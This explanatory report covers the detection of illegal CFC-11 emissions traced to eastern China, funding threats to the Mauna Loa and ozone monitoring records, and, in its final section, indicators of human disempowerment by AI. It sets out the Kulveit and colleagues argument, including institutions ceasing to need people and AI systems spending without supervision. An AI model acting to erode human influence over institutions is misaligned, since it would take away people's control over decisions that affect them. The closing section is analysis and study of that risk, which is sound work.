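Their own, more detailed calculation also gave 54,000 tonnes.

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, estimates that the mole fraction fell by only 1.1 ppt a year from 2014 to 2018. It was then about 230 ppt, so emissions had risen to −1.1 + 230/57.5 = 2.9 ppt, or about 72,000 tonnes, a year.

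The lifetime is the weakest number in this calculation. The best estimate at the time was 52 years, but anything from 43 to 67 was plausible. The same sums with different lifetimes give these results, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 | Emissions, 2014–2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 90.0 | 104.9 | 14.9 |
| 52 years | 65.5 | 82.1 | 16.6 |
| 57.5 years | 54.2 | 71.6 | 17.4 |
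| 67 years | 39.2 | 57.6 | 18.4 |

Estimated CFC-11 emissions for 2002–2012 are more than twice as high if the gas is assumed to have the shortest lifetime rather than the longest, but the estimated increase in emissions hardly changes. Scientists could therefore be fairly sure that emissions had risen, even though they were unsure of the total.

Small calibration errors matter more for the increase in emissions. From 2008 to 2012, one type of NOAA instrument showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's instruments did, a difference equivalent to 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016.

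The calculation also assumes that the stratosphere destroys the same fraction of the gas every year. If the circulation carries less CFC-11 up to where sunlight can break it down, the mole fraction near the ground falls more slowly even if emissions have not risen. For this to explain the whole slowdown, the yearly loss would have had to drop from 4.0 to 3.3 ppt, as if the lifetime had suddenly lengthened from 57.5 to about 70 years.

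Smaller changes in circulation are normal. The winds in the tropical stratosphere reverse direction roughly every 14 months, which can distort the emissions estimate for a single year by about 6,000 tonnes, and sometimes by 10,000. Averaging over three to five years removes most of this effect, but it doesn't fully protect against longer changes. Chipperfield and colleagues also describe a change in circulation after 2000 that lasted about six years and that no climate model had predicted.

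### Why circulation could not explain the slowdown

Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012, an increase of about 25%. The one-box sum gives a larger rise partly because it covers slightly different years. It also assumes that the whole atmosphere changes at the rate measured near the ground, but changes in the stratosphere lag by a few years. Montzka and colleagues used a three-box model, with one box for the stratosphere and one for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere.

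As a second test, Montzka and colleagues compared CFC-11 concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most CFC-11 emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, so an increase in emissions should widen the difference between north and south. After 2012 the difference grew by about 50%. Slower mixing of air across the equator could also have caused this, but only if the mixing time had increased from 1.1 to 1.7 years. The researchers checked the mixing time using two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, and found that it had changed by less than 10%.

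They then ran climate models with the observed winds of each year. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated CFC-11 declined faster than the real gas, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow. But the models also showed that unusual circulation had contributed to the slowdown and might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Scientists later corrected for circulation and still found a rise of 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, so Chipperfield and colleagues consider such a large contribution unlikely.

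The most direct evidence came from Mauna Loa. Every autumn since 2009, the flasks with more HCFC-22 had also contained more dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, because eastern Asia emits a lot of both. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Weather data showed that the air in the samples with high concentrations had passed over eastern Asia. A change in the stratosphere might slow the decline of CFC-11, but it would not make CFC-11 rise and fall with industrial pollution.

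The extra emissions could have come from old foam leaking faster rather than from new production. But for the reported production figures to be right, the share of the bank that escaped each year would have had to double within about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings could release more gas, but the increase should have started in the developed countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, and emissions in the United States were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

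### Tracing the plumes to eastern China

Air at remote stations is well mixed, so it is good for global estimates but gives little information about where a gas came from. To find the source, scientists needed stations close enough to it for the wind to bring distinct plumes. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Some plumes at Gosan between 2013 and 2017 raised CFC-11 as much as 50 to 70 ppt above background, more than in earlier years.

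A station may record a larger plume because the source is larger or because the wind blows more directly from it. Scientists separate the two by inverse modelling. They use weather data to calculate where the air at the station has been and how much a given release in each area would raise each reading. Then they use the readings to estimate the releases.

Suppose there are only two source areas. For every 1,000 tonnes that area A emits in a year, the calculation predicts an extra 2 ppt at the station on Monday and 0.5 ppt on Tuesday, when the wind has changed. For area B, it predicts 0.5 and 1 ppt. If the instrument measures 13 ppt above the background on Monday and 5 ppt on Tuesday, then

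2*a* + 0.5*b* = 13

0.5*a* + *b* = 5

where *a* and *b* are the emissions in thousands of tonnes a year. The only solution is 6,000 tonnes from A and 2,000 from B. If the wind had been the same on both days, the two equations would have contained the same information and nobody could have separated the areas.

Real inversions involve many more areas and readings, and no set of emissions fits every reading exactly. Scientists therefore start with a first estimate of the emissions and adjust it until it fits the measurements as closely as their errors justify. An error in the simulated wind or the assumed background will still produce an error in the result.

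Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, they locate the increase mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no similar rise.

Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts eastern China's share of the global rise at 40 to 60%. Chipperfield and colleagues give 60 ± 40%, a wider range because both the regional and global increases are uncertain. By the Science News estimate, roughly half of the extra gas came from places nobody could identify. The method shows only where CFC-11 escaped, so a foam maker in Shandong could have bought it from a plant somewhere else.

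### Enforcement and the fall in emissions

According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 despite the ban. Chinese authorities then found and closed some illegal production plants. The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but they showed that the problem extended well beyond a few workshops.

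Only 25 to 45% of the CFC-11 used in insulating foam escapes while workers make and install the foam. The treaty's technology panel therefore estimated that the observed rise in emissions required producing 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Measurements of carbon tetrachloride, the usual raw material for CFC-11, also pointed to new production, because leaking foam would not have caused the changes they showed. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to about 11,000 in 2014–2017, and then returned to about 6,000.

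In February 2021 two research teams reported that CFC-11 emissions had fallen again. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes according to Chipperfield and colleagues. The pandemic came too late to explain this drop. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) put emissions there at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level before 2013 and about 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017. By early 2020 the mole fraction of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling by 2.3 ppt a year, the fastest decline since measurements began.

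Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global decline, about the same as its share of the rise. The emissions nobody had located therefore seem to have fallen at about the same time. They may have come from businesses that depended on the same suppliers, or the inversions may have underestimated eastern China's emissions.

The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, although air measurements cannot separate the effect of closing plants from the effect of publicity. Some changes had begun earlier. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11, dropped sharply after 2016. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard their measurements in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* as evidence that the country has phased out CFC-12.

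Emissions began to rise in 2013, and Montzka and colleagues published their finding in May 2018. By 2019, emissions had returned to their earlier level. Part of the five-year delay in publication was unavoidable. The estimate for 2013 was only slightly higher than those for previous years, and scientists need measurements up to the middle of the following year to calculate a year's emissions. The first clearly high value, for 2014, was therefore available in mid-2015 at the earliest. A strong El Niño then disturbed atmospheric circulation in late 2015 and early 2016, which was a good reason to wait for more data.

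The damage was small because the emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that these emissions will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. If total emissions had stayed at about 67,000 tonnes a year, stratospheric chlorine and bromine would have returned to 1980 levels about 7 years later at middle latitudes and 20 years later over the poles.

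### Old foam and regions without stations

A return to the old level does not prove that all illegal production stopped, because emissions should have kept falling after 2010 as the bank emptied. Nobody knows how fast they should have fallen. Emissions in 2019 were about 7,000 tonnes higher than they would have been if the slow decline of 2002–2012 had continued. Under the technology panel's assumptions about how long foam and equipment last, the excess could have been as large as 50,000 tonnes. The illegal production also added foam to the bank, and that foam will leak for decades and make later production harder to detect.

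Scientists located part of the increase only because Gosan happened to be downwind. They can usually trace emissions within about 1,000 kilometres of a station, and there are no suitable stations for most of Africa, South America and large parts of Asia. If the foam makers had been in one of those regions, scientists would have known that global emissions had risen, but not where.

This is already a problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate that 14,200 ± 700 tonnes escaped in 2023, while known sources account for only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The gas's lifetime adds much less uncertainty than it does for CFC-11, because HFC-23 survives for more than 200 years and nearly all of it stays in the air. The measured rise of 0.97 ppt in a year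 alone corresponds to about 12,000 tonnes.

Reports and measurements of HFC-23 had agreed well for twenty years until a gap opened in 2015. The gap grew as a few developing countries reported that they were destroying or reusing much more of the gas. Factories may have destroyed less than they claimed, but unknown sources could also be responsible.

Regional measurements account for only 43% of the HFC-23 emitted in 2023. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes, while the government reported 900 for the whole country. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent estimates from air measurements, but these five countries report only about 7% of the HFC-23 that factories generate. Either some of them generate far more than they report, or much of the gas comes from unmonitored parts of China or from unidentified sources.

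Feedstocks are another source of unexpected emissions. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports a projection by Reimann and colleagues that 3.6% of production will escape between 2024 and 2100 under present practices. That is about seven times the share negotiators had assumed.

Governments have been discussing the missing stations since the CFC-11 case. Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed* (2021) describes a pilot project to find gaps in the network and suitable sites for new stations. Experts have since chosen ten priority sites, including Vietnam and either India or Bangladesh, according to Báo Mới's *Việt Nam được xem xét trong mạng lưới giám sát khí quyển* (2026). Being on the list does not yet guarantee Vietnam a station. The Ozone Secretariat has built an online tool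 for estimating the cost of a station, and in June 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside money for pilot monitoring projects.

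## How long records are interrupted, cut and kept going

A monitoring station needs funding every year for decades. The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa has a three-month gap in 1964, after Congress cut the federal budget, and a gap of about ten days in 2022, when a lava flow blocked the road.

### Why monitoring is hard to fund

Research agencies tend to judge a proposal by what is new in it. A proposal to measure carbon dioxide for a 31st year, in the same place and by the same method, therefore looks repetitive to reviewers, even though that consistency makes the record valuable.

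In *A Vital Challenge*, the journalist Andrew Revkin quotes the physicist Will Happer on how Congress responds to requests for money for long-term monitoring: "Aren't you finished yet?" Happer, a leading candidate for science adviser in Donald Trump's first term, believes more carbon dioxide is good for the world, but he told Revkin in 2025 that he hoped well-calibrated measurements of the atmosphere and oceans would continue indefinitely.

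The later years of a record are more useful than the early ones for finding a slow trend. With uncorrelated noise, extending a record from 30 to 40 years makes the smallest detectable trend about 35% smaller. Scientists can also use long records to answer questions that nobody had asked at the start. In the mid-1990s, after almost forty years of measurements, Keeling and his colleagues reported two results that he could not have promised in a proposal: the northern lands and oceans outside the tropics absorbed more carbon dioxide than expected, and the growing season had lengthened.

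Funders also have reasonable grounds for closing some stations. Money spent on a fortieth year of measurements cannot go to a new experiment, and some stations add little to what nearby stations record. But closing a station does no visible harm at first, and the scientists who will need its data may still be at school, so agencies are likely to close too many.

### Keeling's disputes with his funders

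In *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*, Keeling (1998) complained about his disputes with federal officials who wanted to cut his funding, take over his measurements, or both. In 1964, Scripps and Mauna Loa both lost staff to budget cuts ordered by Congress, and the measurements stopped. The monthly record has no values for February, March or April of that year.

Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* credits Keeling's persistence with saving the programme. It also describes the programme as continuing "without interruption" since the late 1950s, so even Scripps itself can overlook the gap. In Antarctica, money for the continuous analyser ran out and Scripps had to rely on flask samples.

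The next threat came because the record had become important. In 1965 Keeling helped write a report for the president's science advisers, which recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue precise measurements for at least several decades. Within weeks Lester Machta, a programme manager at the Bureau, wrote to invite a Swedish expert to help start a worldwide monitoring programme, citing the recommendation but leaving out the collaborators. Sundquist and Keeling found this letter in the elder Keeling's files, along with one from March 1966 in which Machta hoped that government scientists would relieve the elder Keeling of any need to study long-term changes, so that creative scientists could work on other questions.

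In 1965 Machta had asked what would happen to the supply of reference gases if Keeling changed his interests or became unable to continue. His concern was reasonable, because a record that depends on one person is fragile and an agency can outlast any career. But neither of the government bodies he proposed had yet shown that it could do the work, and he underestimated how much research it involved. A technician following a fixed procedure would have had little reason to look for the 3 ppm error from the nitrogen mixtures. In 1973 Keeling warned that such technical problems might never be properly solved "simply because they bore people."

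Officials at NOAA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, kept trying to move all the measurements to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme with funding but set conditions that Sundquist and Keeling call bizarre. The programme had to undergo a "mandated convergence" with NOAA and make two new discoveries a year. Scientists who measure the atmosphere every week cannot promise discoveries, because they may find nothing new for years.

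According to Scripps, the worst threat came in the early 1980s, when the three agencies coordinated their plans. Coordination is usually a way to save money, so a second set of measurements on the same mountain looked like waste. Ralph Keeling inherited his father's programme, so his account favours Scripps, but Machta's letters support it.

The elder Keeling funded his carbon dioxide record mainly through two- or three-year NSF grants. NASA, the United Nations and the American electricity companies' research institute also funded him at times. Good reviews from other scientists were easier to get than steady money, because the agencies kept changing their priorities.

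### The eruption of 2022

Mauna Loa began erupting late on 27 November 2022, for the first time since 1984. The next day, lava crossed the observatory's access road and cut the power line, though it did not reach the observatory itself. The NOAA and Scripps analysers both stopped, and nobody could drive up to fill the weekly flasks.

NOAA needed another high site with clean air and electricity. It found one near the telescopes on Maunakea, a volcano about 34 kilometres north of Mauna Loa, and began measuring there on 8 December. Scripps also measured there temporarily. In March 2023, NOAA staff used solar panels and batteries to restart a Scripps analyser at Mauna Loa. NOAA's own measurements at Mauna Loa resumed in July.

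The gap of about ten days did little damage to the record, since carbon dioxide normally rises by only a few tenths of a part per million in that time. Combining data from the two sites was riskier. NOAA included the Maunakea values from December 2022 to 4 July 2023 in its Mauna Loa series, with a note giving the dates. If the air at the higher site had contained more or less carbon dioxide, the series would have shifted to a different level in December and back in July.

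Because the Scripps analyser returned early, its readings from Mauna Loa could be compared with NOAA's from Maunakea. For May 2023, NOAA reported 424.0 ppm and Scripps reported 423.78 ppm. The difference was about the same in February 2024, when both were back on Mauna Loa. One month of comparison cannot rule out a small offset between the sites, but even an offset of 0.2 ppm for seven months would hardly affect a trend over more than sixty years.

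The observers were lucky to have a second tall volcano nearby, with a road and a power supply. They would have no such alternative if an accident happened at the South Pole.

### The American budgets for 2026 and 2027

NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder measures greenhouse gases and ozone around the world. It belongs to the agency's research arm, the Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research. The Trump administration has twice proposed abolishing that office. A budget request has no force until Congress passes a spending law, so the table lists requests and laws separately.

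| Fiscal year | What the administration proposed | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No money for the research office; closure of all NOAA's research laboratories | Rejected the closures and passed a law keeping the office, with about $6.1 billion for NOAA as a whole |
| 2027 | About $4.5 billion for NOAA; abolition of the research office | No law by mid-November 2026; bills in both chambers would keep total funding close to the 2026 level |

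Congress settled on $634 million for the research office for 2026, according to Freedman's *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* (2026). Trump signed the funding law in January, according to KGOU's *Federal funding law includes money for Oklahoma weather, climate institutions* (2026).

The proposal for 2027 would also cut funding for Mauna Loa itself, according to *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). In April the House published a bill with smaller cuts to environmental and research programmes (Picon, 2026, *House proposes cuts to NOAA, science in new funding bill*). The version approved by the House committee would set NOAA's total funding about 1% below its 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*.

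The Senate committee released its draft in November. The draft rejects the abolition of the research office and keeps funding for most of the office's programmes level or slightly higher (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). Both chambers still have to agree on a text, and the president has to sign it. The fiscal year began on 1 October, so the laboratory was already working without a settled budget.

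Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news service, reports that the White House said the 2027 cuts would target climate work. It also reports that Neil Jacobs, the head of NOAA, told a House committee in April that the cuts would not curtail the agency's research projects. These statements are hard to reconcile for greenhouse gas monitoring, which is climate work. NOAA could move a project to another office when it closes the current one, but its total budget would be about a fifth smaller.

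The request would cut one programme of sustained ocean observations by 79%, according to the House Science Committee (2026). NOAA plans to spend most of the remainder on its floating instruments and on data that improve forecasts. A carbon dioxide record does not improve weather forecasts, so it would be a low priority if the same rule applied.

A laboratory can also run short of money after Congress has approved its funding. In April 2026 the University of Colorado institute that employs some of the Boulder laboratory's scientists and administrative staff warned them of unpaid leave if funds did not arrive by 15 May. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) reports that NOAA had stopped processing grants until a spending plan was approved. The institute blamed the White House budget office for not releasing the money. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat,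 said this clearly violated the law.

The institute's director, Waleed Abdalati, warned of lost observations and said of the monitoring work that "it's much easier to break than it is to reconstitute". His institute stood to lose the money, but the history of these records supports him, since staff hired later cannot take the measurements that were missed.

NOAA published a July average for Mauna Loa, so measurements there continued past the May deadline. In October its observers were still measuring ozone at the South Pole. Congress has therefore kept the laboratory open so far, but it has been less successful at giving staff the security to plan several years ahead. This matters because a primary gas standard needs decades of history.

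### Fewer ozone stations

The ozone network depends on many national budgets, and it is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing. The number of active traditional stations has reportedly fallen from about 130 to about 110, a loss of about 15%.

The effect of closures depends on which stations close. In central Europe, where stations are close together, scientists can estimate much of what a missing one would have measured. On a remote island or in the tropics, the nearest alternative may be thousands of kilometres away. Losing a short record also does less harm than losing a long one. If a station with sixty years of data closes and a new one opens in another country, the number of stations stays the same, but scientists will need decades of data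 from the new station to detect a trend there.

Satellites cover the areas without stations, but scientists need ground measurements to check them, as the TOMS drift showed. Stations are closing at a bad time, because ozone is recovering more slowly than it declined, and the recovery is harder to detect.

### What depends on one laboratory

NOAA's laboratory in Boulder keeps Dobson No. 83, the world standard for ozone, and the primary cylinders for the carbon dioxide scale. If the laboratory closed, stations would go on using their calibrated instruments and cylinders, and their data would look normal in the first year.

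The errors would build up later, as the secondary gas standards ran out and the regional Dobsons missed their comparisons with No. 83. By the time scientists noticed that stations disagreed, the people who knew how to run the standards might have retired or found other jobs.

Other laboratories could take over some of the work. Scripps has its own manometer and carbon dioxide scale, there are regional Dobson centres, and Canada maintains the three reference Brewers in Toronto. But they would need time to compare their standards with NOAA's before NOAA stopped, as Scripps and NOAA did with the carbon dioxide standards in the 1990s. A sudden closure would prevent that comparison, and any difference between the old and new standards could become a level shift in every station's record.

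The ozone record is also vulnerable at Mauna Loa, because a blocked road there can delay the calibration of Dobson instrument No. 83 and therefore of the whole Dobson network.

### Ways of keeping a record going

Running duplicate programmes has been the most successful way to keep a long record going. Scripps could continue measuring if NOAA abandoned Mauna Loa, and the budget requests of 2026 and 2027 have shown that Keeling was right to insist on a second set of measurements.

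The two programmes still share too many risks. They use the same road and power line, so one lava flow stopped both. They also depend largely on the same government for money. The 2027 US budget request included major cuts to the research divisions of NSF, the most regular source of Keeling's funding. A satellite would not have been a safe substitute either, because the 2026 request would have ended NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, which measures carbon dioxide from space. Adding a programme paid for by another country would protect the record better than adding another American one.

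University programmes can draw on several funders, and Scripps argues that this protected its record from changes in any one agency's policy. The programme's modest size also let it concentrate on quality. But a university would struggle to supply reference gases to the whole world, so university programmes suit individual records better than networks.

International designation gives a station a recognised purpose and common standards. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, the ozone network became part of WMO's Global Atmosphere Watch, which is mandated to monitor the ozone layer's recovery. Designation may help a national weather service persuade its finance ministry to keep a station open, but the country usually still has to pay for it. The ozone network has shrunk despite this mandate and the Vienna Convention's duty of systematic observation, so designation offers little protection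 without funding.

Private donors could also help fund long records. Ralph Keeling formed the Keeling Curve Foundation because he considered federal support for them too inconsistent. The foundation aims to raise money from philanthropists, companies and governments for many kinds of Earth observation. Revkin, who has advised the foundation, writes that the Keeling Curve's budget is declining.

A few records are cheap enough for donors to make a difference. In 2014 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and his wife Wendy gave Scripps $500,000 over five years for its carbon dioxide measurements, or $100,000 a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $2.5 million to provide that permanently. To fund NOAA's research office, which does far more than monitoring, it would need almost $16 billion. Philanthropy could keep Scripps measuring through a budget cut, but it could not replace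 NOAA.

Donors can lose interest as easily as officials, so an endowment is safer than a series of gifts. Its founders would also need to decide what it must pay for, since a fund that covers only the analyser on the mountain would leave out the calibration laboratory that the analyser's readings depend on.

In May 2026 Revkin asked Betsy Weatherhead, who led the work on detection times, what would show that countries were again committed to observing the planet closely. She said this was already happening, largely outside the United States.

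## What existing indicators show about human influence under AI

Nobody keeps a record of human influence like the long-term records of carbon dioxide and ozone. But governments, companies and researchers already publish several data series about AI that might show whether people are losing influence. How useful each series is depends on how one expects that loss to happen.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

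Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation, so they have to look after people to some extent even when nobody is deliberately influencing them. If AI could do the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken.

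In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI did most of the work, the money now paid in wages would go to the owners of AI systems instead, and firms would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

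Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and for soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse an order. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had automated its security forces would have less to fear from an angry public. In culture, AI could produce much of what people read and watch, and take the place of friends.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its rivals. The effects could also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can lobby for laws that make it easier.

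Kulveit and colleagues also presented the argument in a position paper at a leading machine learning conference in July 2025. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers found the argument worth debating, but is weaker evidence that it is true. The argument assumes that AI will outcompete people at nearly everything, which nobody has shown. Being needed has also never guaranteed people influence, since slave owners depended completely on the labour of people who had none. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on people, but reply that such societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove even this limit.

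### Whether ownership and law would protect people

People can control things without working. A pensioner who owns shares has a claim on a company's profits, and voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. So people might keep control through property and law even if AI did all the work.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about property with an example from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs, because the new wealth grew much faster than the old. The example is a good warning to people whose savings are in houses or older industries, but it is less convincing for people who own shares in AI companies, since they would own the source of the new wealth.

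Their answer on redistribution is stronger. If citizens live on payments from the state, the government no longer depends on them. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people rely even more on a political system that was becoming less responsive.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its example is rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil rather than from taxing their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly wealthy. They are better examples of countries where people live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has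 remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place, which supports acting early.

Laws can also stay in force after they stop having much effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. A minister might still sign every law but rely on an AI system to draft it, explain it and advise on whether to sign. Counting voters and shareholders would not reveal this loss, so an observer would have to find out whether their votes and shares still changed anything.

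### Capability, use and influence

For ozone, scientists measured the amount of each CFC that industry emitted, the amount in the air, and the amount of ozone lost. The corresponding quantities for AI are its capability, how much people use it, and human influence, meaning whether people's wishes still decide outcomes.

The comparison with CFCs is loose. Once released, CFCs drift into the stratosphere regardless of what people choose, but people can choose not to use a capable AI system. Scientists could also estimate the ozone loss from a given amount of CFCs, but nobody knows how much influence people lose when AI use rises by a given amount.

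Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of indicators. The table sorts them by what they mostly measure.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP, and a separate share for AI | Use |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Use |
| Economy | Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Use |
| Economy | Division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Use |
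| Culture | AI's ability to persuade people, move them and create ideologies | Capability |
| Culture | Share of popular content that AI creates | Use |
| Culture | Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Use |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Use |
| Politics | Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them | Influence, indirectly |
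| Politics | How far voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Influence |

They also suggest tracking AI's part in activities such as lobbying, which turn economic power into political power.

Even in this list, which was written to detect disempowerment, most of the indicators measure how much AI is used. Labour's share of GDP has a baseline of over a century, but it measures what people earn rather than what they decide, and it might start to fall only after companies had handed many decisions to AI.

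The data that organisations already publish are even more concentrated on capability and use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a large annual collection of statistics, has chapters on subjects such as technical performance, the economy and public opinion. Opinion polls record what people want, but not whether they get it. The report warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reviews figures on investment, adoption by firms, robots, data-centre electricity and the labour market, and concludes that no single one is enough. Even together, they would not show whose wishes decide outcomes.

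One of the newest series also measures capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible level shift in the series. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4 and may not have corrected the series for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have raised the measure even if the models had not become worse.

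### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The US government's main series on AI use comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all American employers outside farming and produces new data every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). From September 2023, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation.

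In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms count AI they used for marketing or accounting. In the European Union, about 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, and 35% use it for marketing and sales.

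Reported AI adoption among firms shows a clear level shift of about 7 percentage points where the survey question changed. Some of that rise was probably real, since firms may have started using AI between the last survey with the old question and the first with the new one. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have grown by more than 6 percentage points a year since the start of 2024, about twice the rate under the old question alone. The writer Dror Poleg avoids this error by showing a break in his chart where the question changed.

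The true level is even less certain than the size of the step. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms told the Bureau that they used AI in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated from the pattern in Europe that about 34% would have reported using it for any purpose, twice the share recorded with the new question later that year. European surveys list eight specific technologies, which probably reminds respondents of uses they would otherwise forget. Researchers who accepted the low American figures had concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

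The result also depends on whether analysts count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that by 9 August 2026, the share using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Most firms are small, so the overall share was probably not far above a fifth, close to what firms had expected.

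Firms' expectations were also accurate the year before. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). This suggests that firms answer the question fairly consistently.

The series could also drift without any change in the wording. If people stop thinking of familiar software as AI, a firm might answer no even though it still uses the same program.

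The survey's main weakness as a measure of human influence is that firms can answer only yes or no. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as an insurer that lets an AI system reject claims. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the Bureau's extra questions now cover 15 business functions, including finance and human resources, as well as changes to training and workflow. These questions can show where firms use AI, but not who makes the final decision.

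### METR's time horizons

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. It gets most of its money from private philanthropies and free computing credits from the AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Its best-known series is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

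*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to set an upper bound for Opus 4.6. To place a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

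In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 20-hour horizon and a 200-hour one might look much the same, so the chart can no longer reliably show whether progress is speeding up. NASA's ozone software had a similar limit at the low end of its range.

METR could add harder tasks, but people would have to spend days or weeks completing each one to measure how long it takes. Lee also notes that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work, where people depend on each other and may change their goals.

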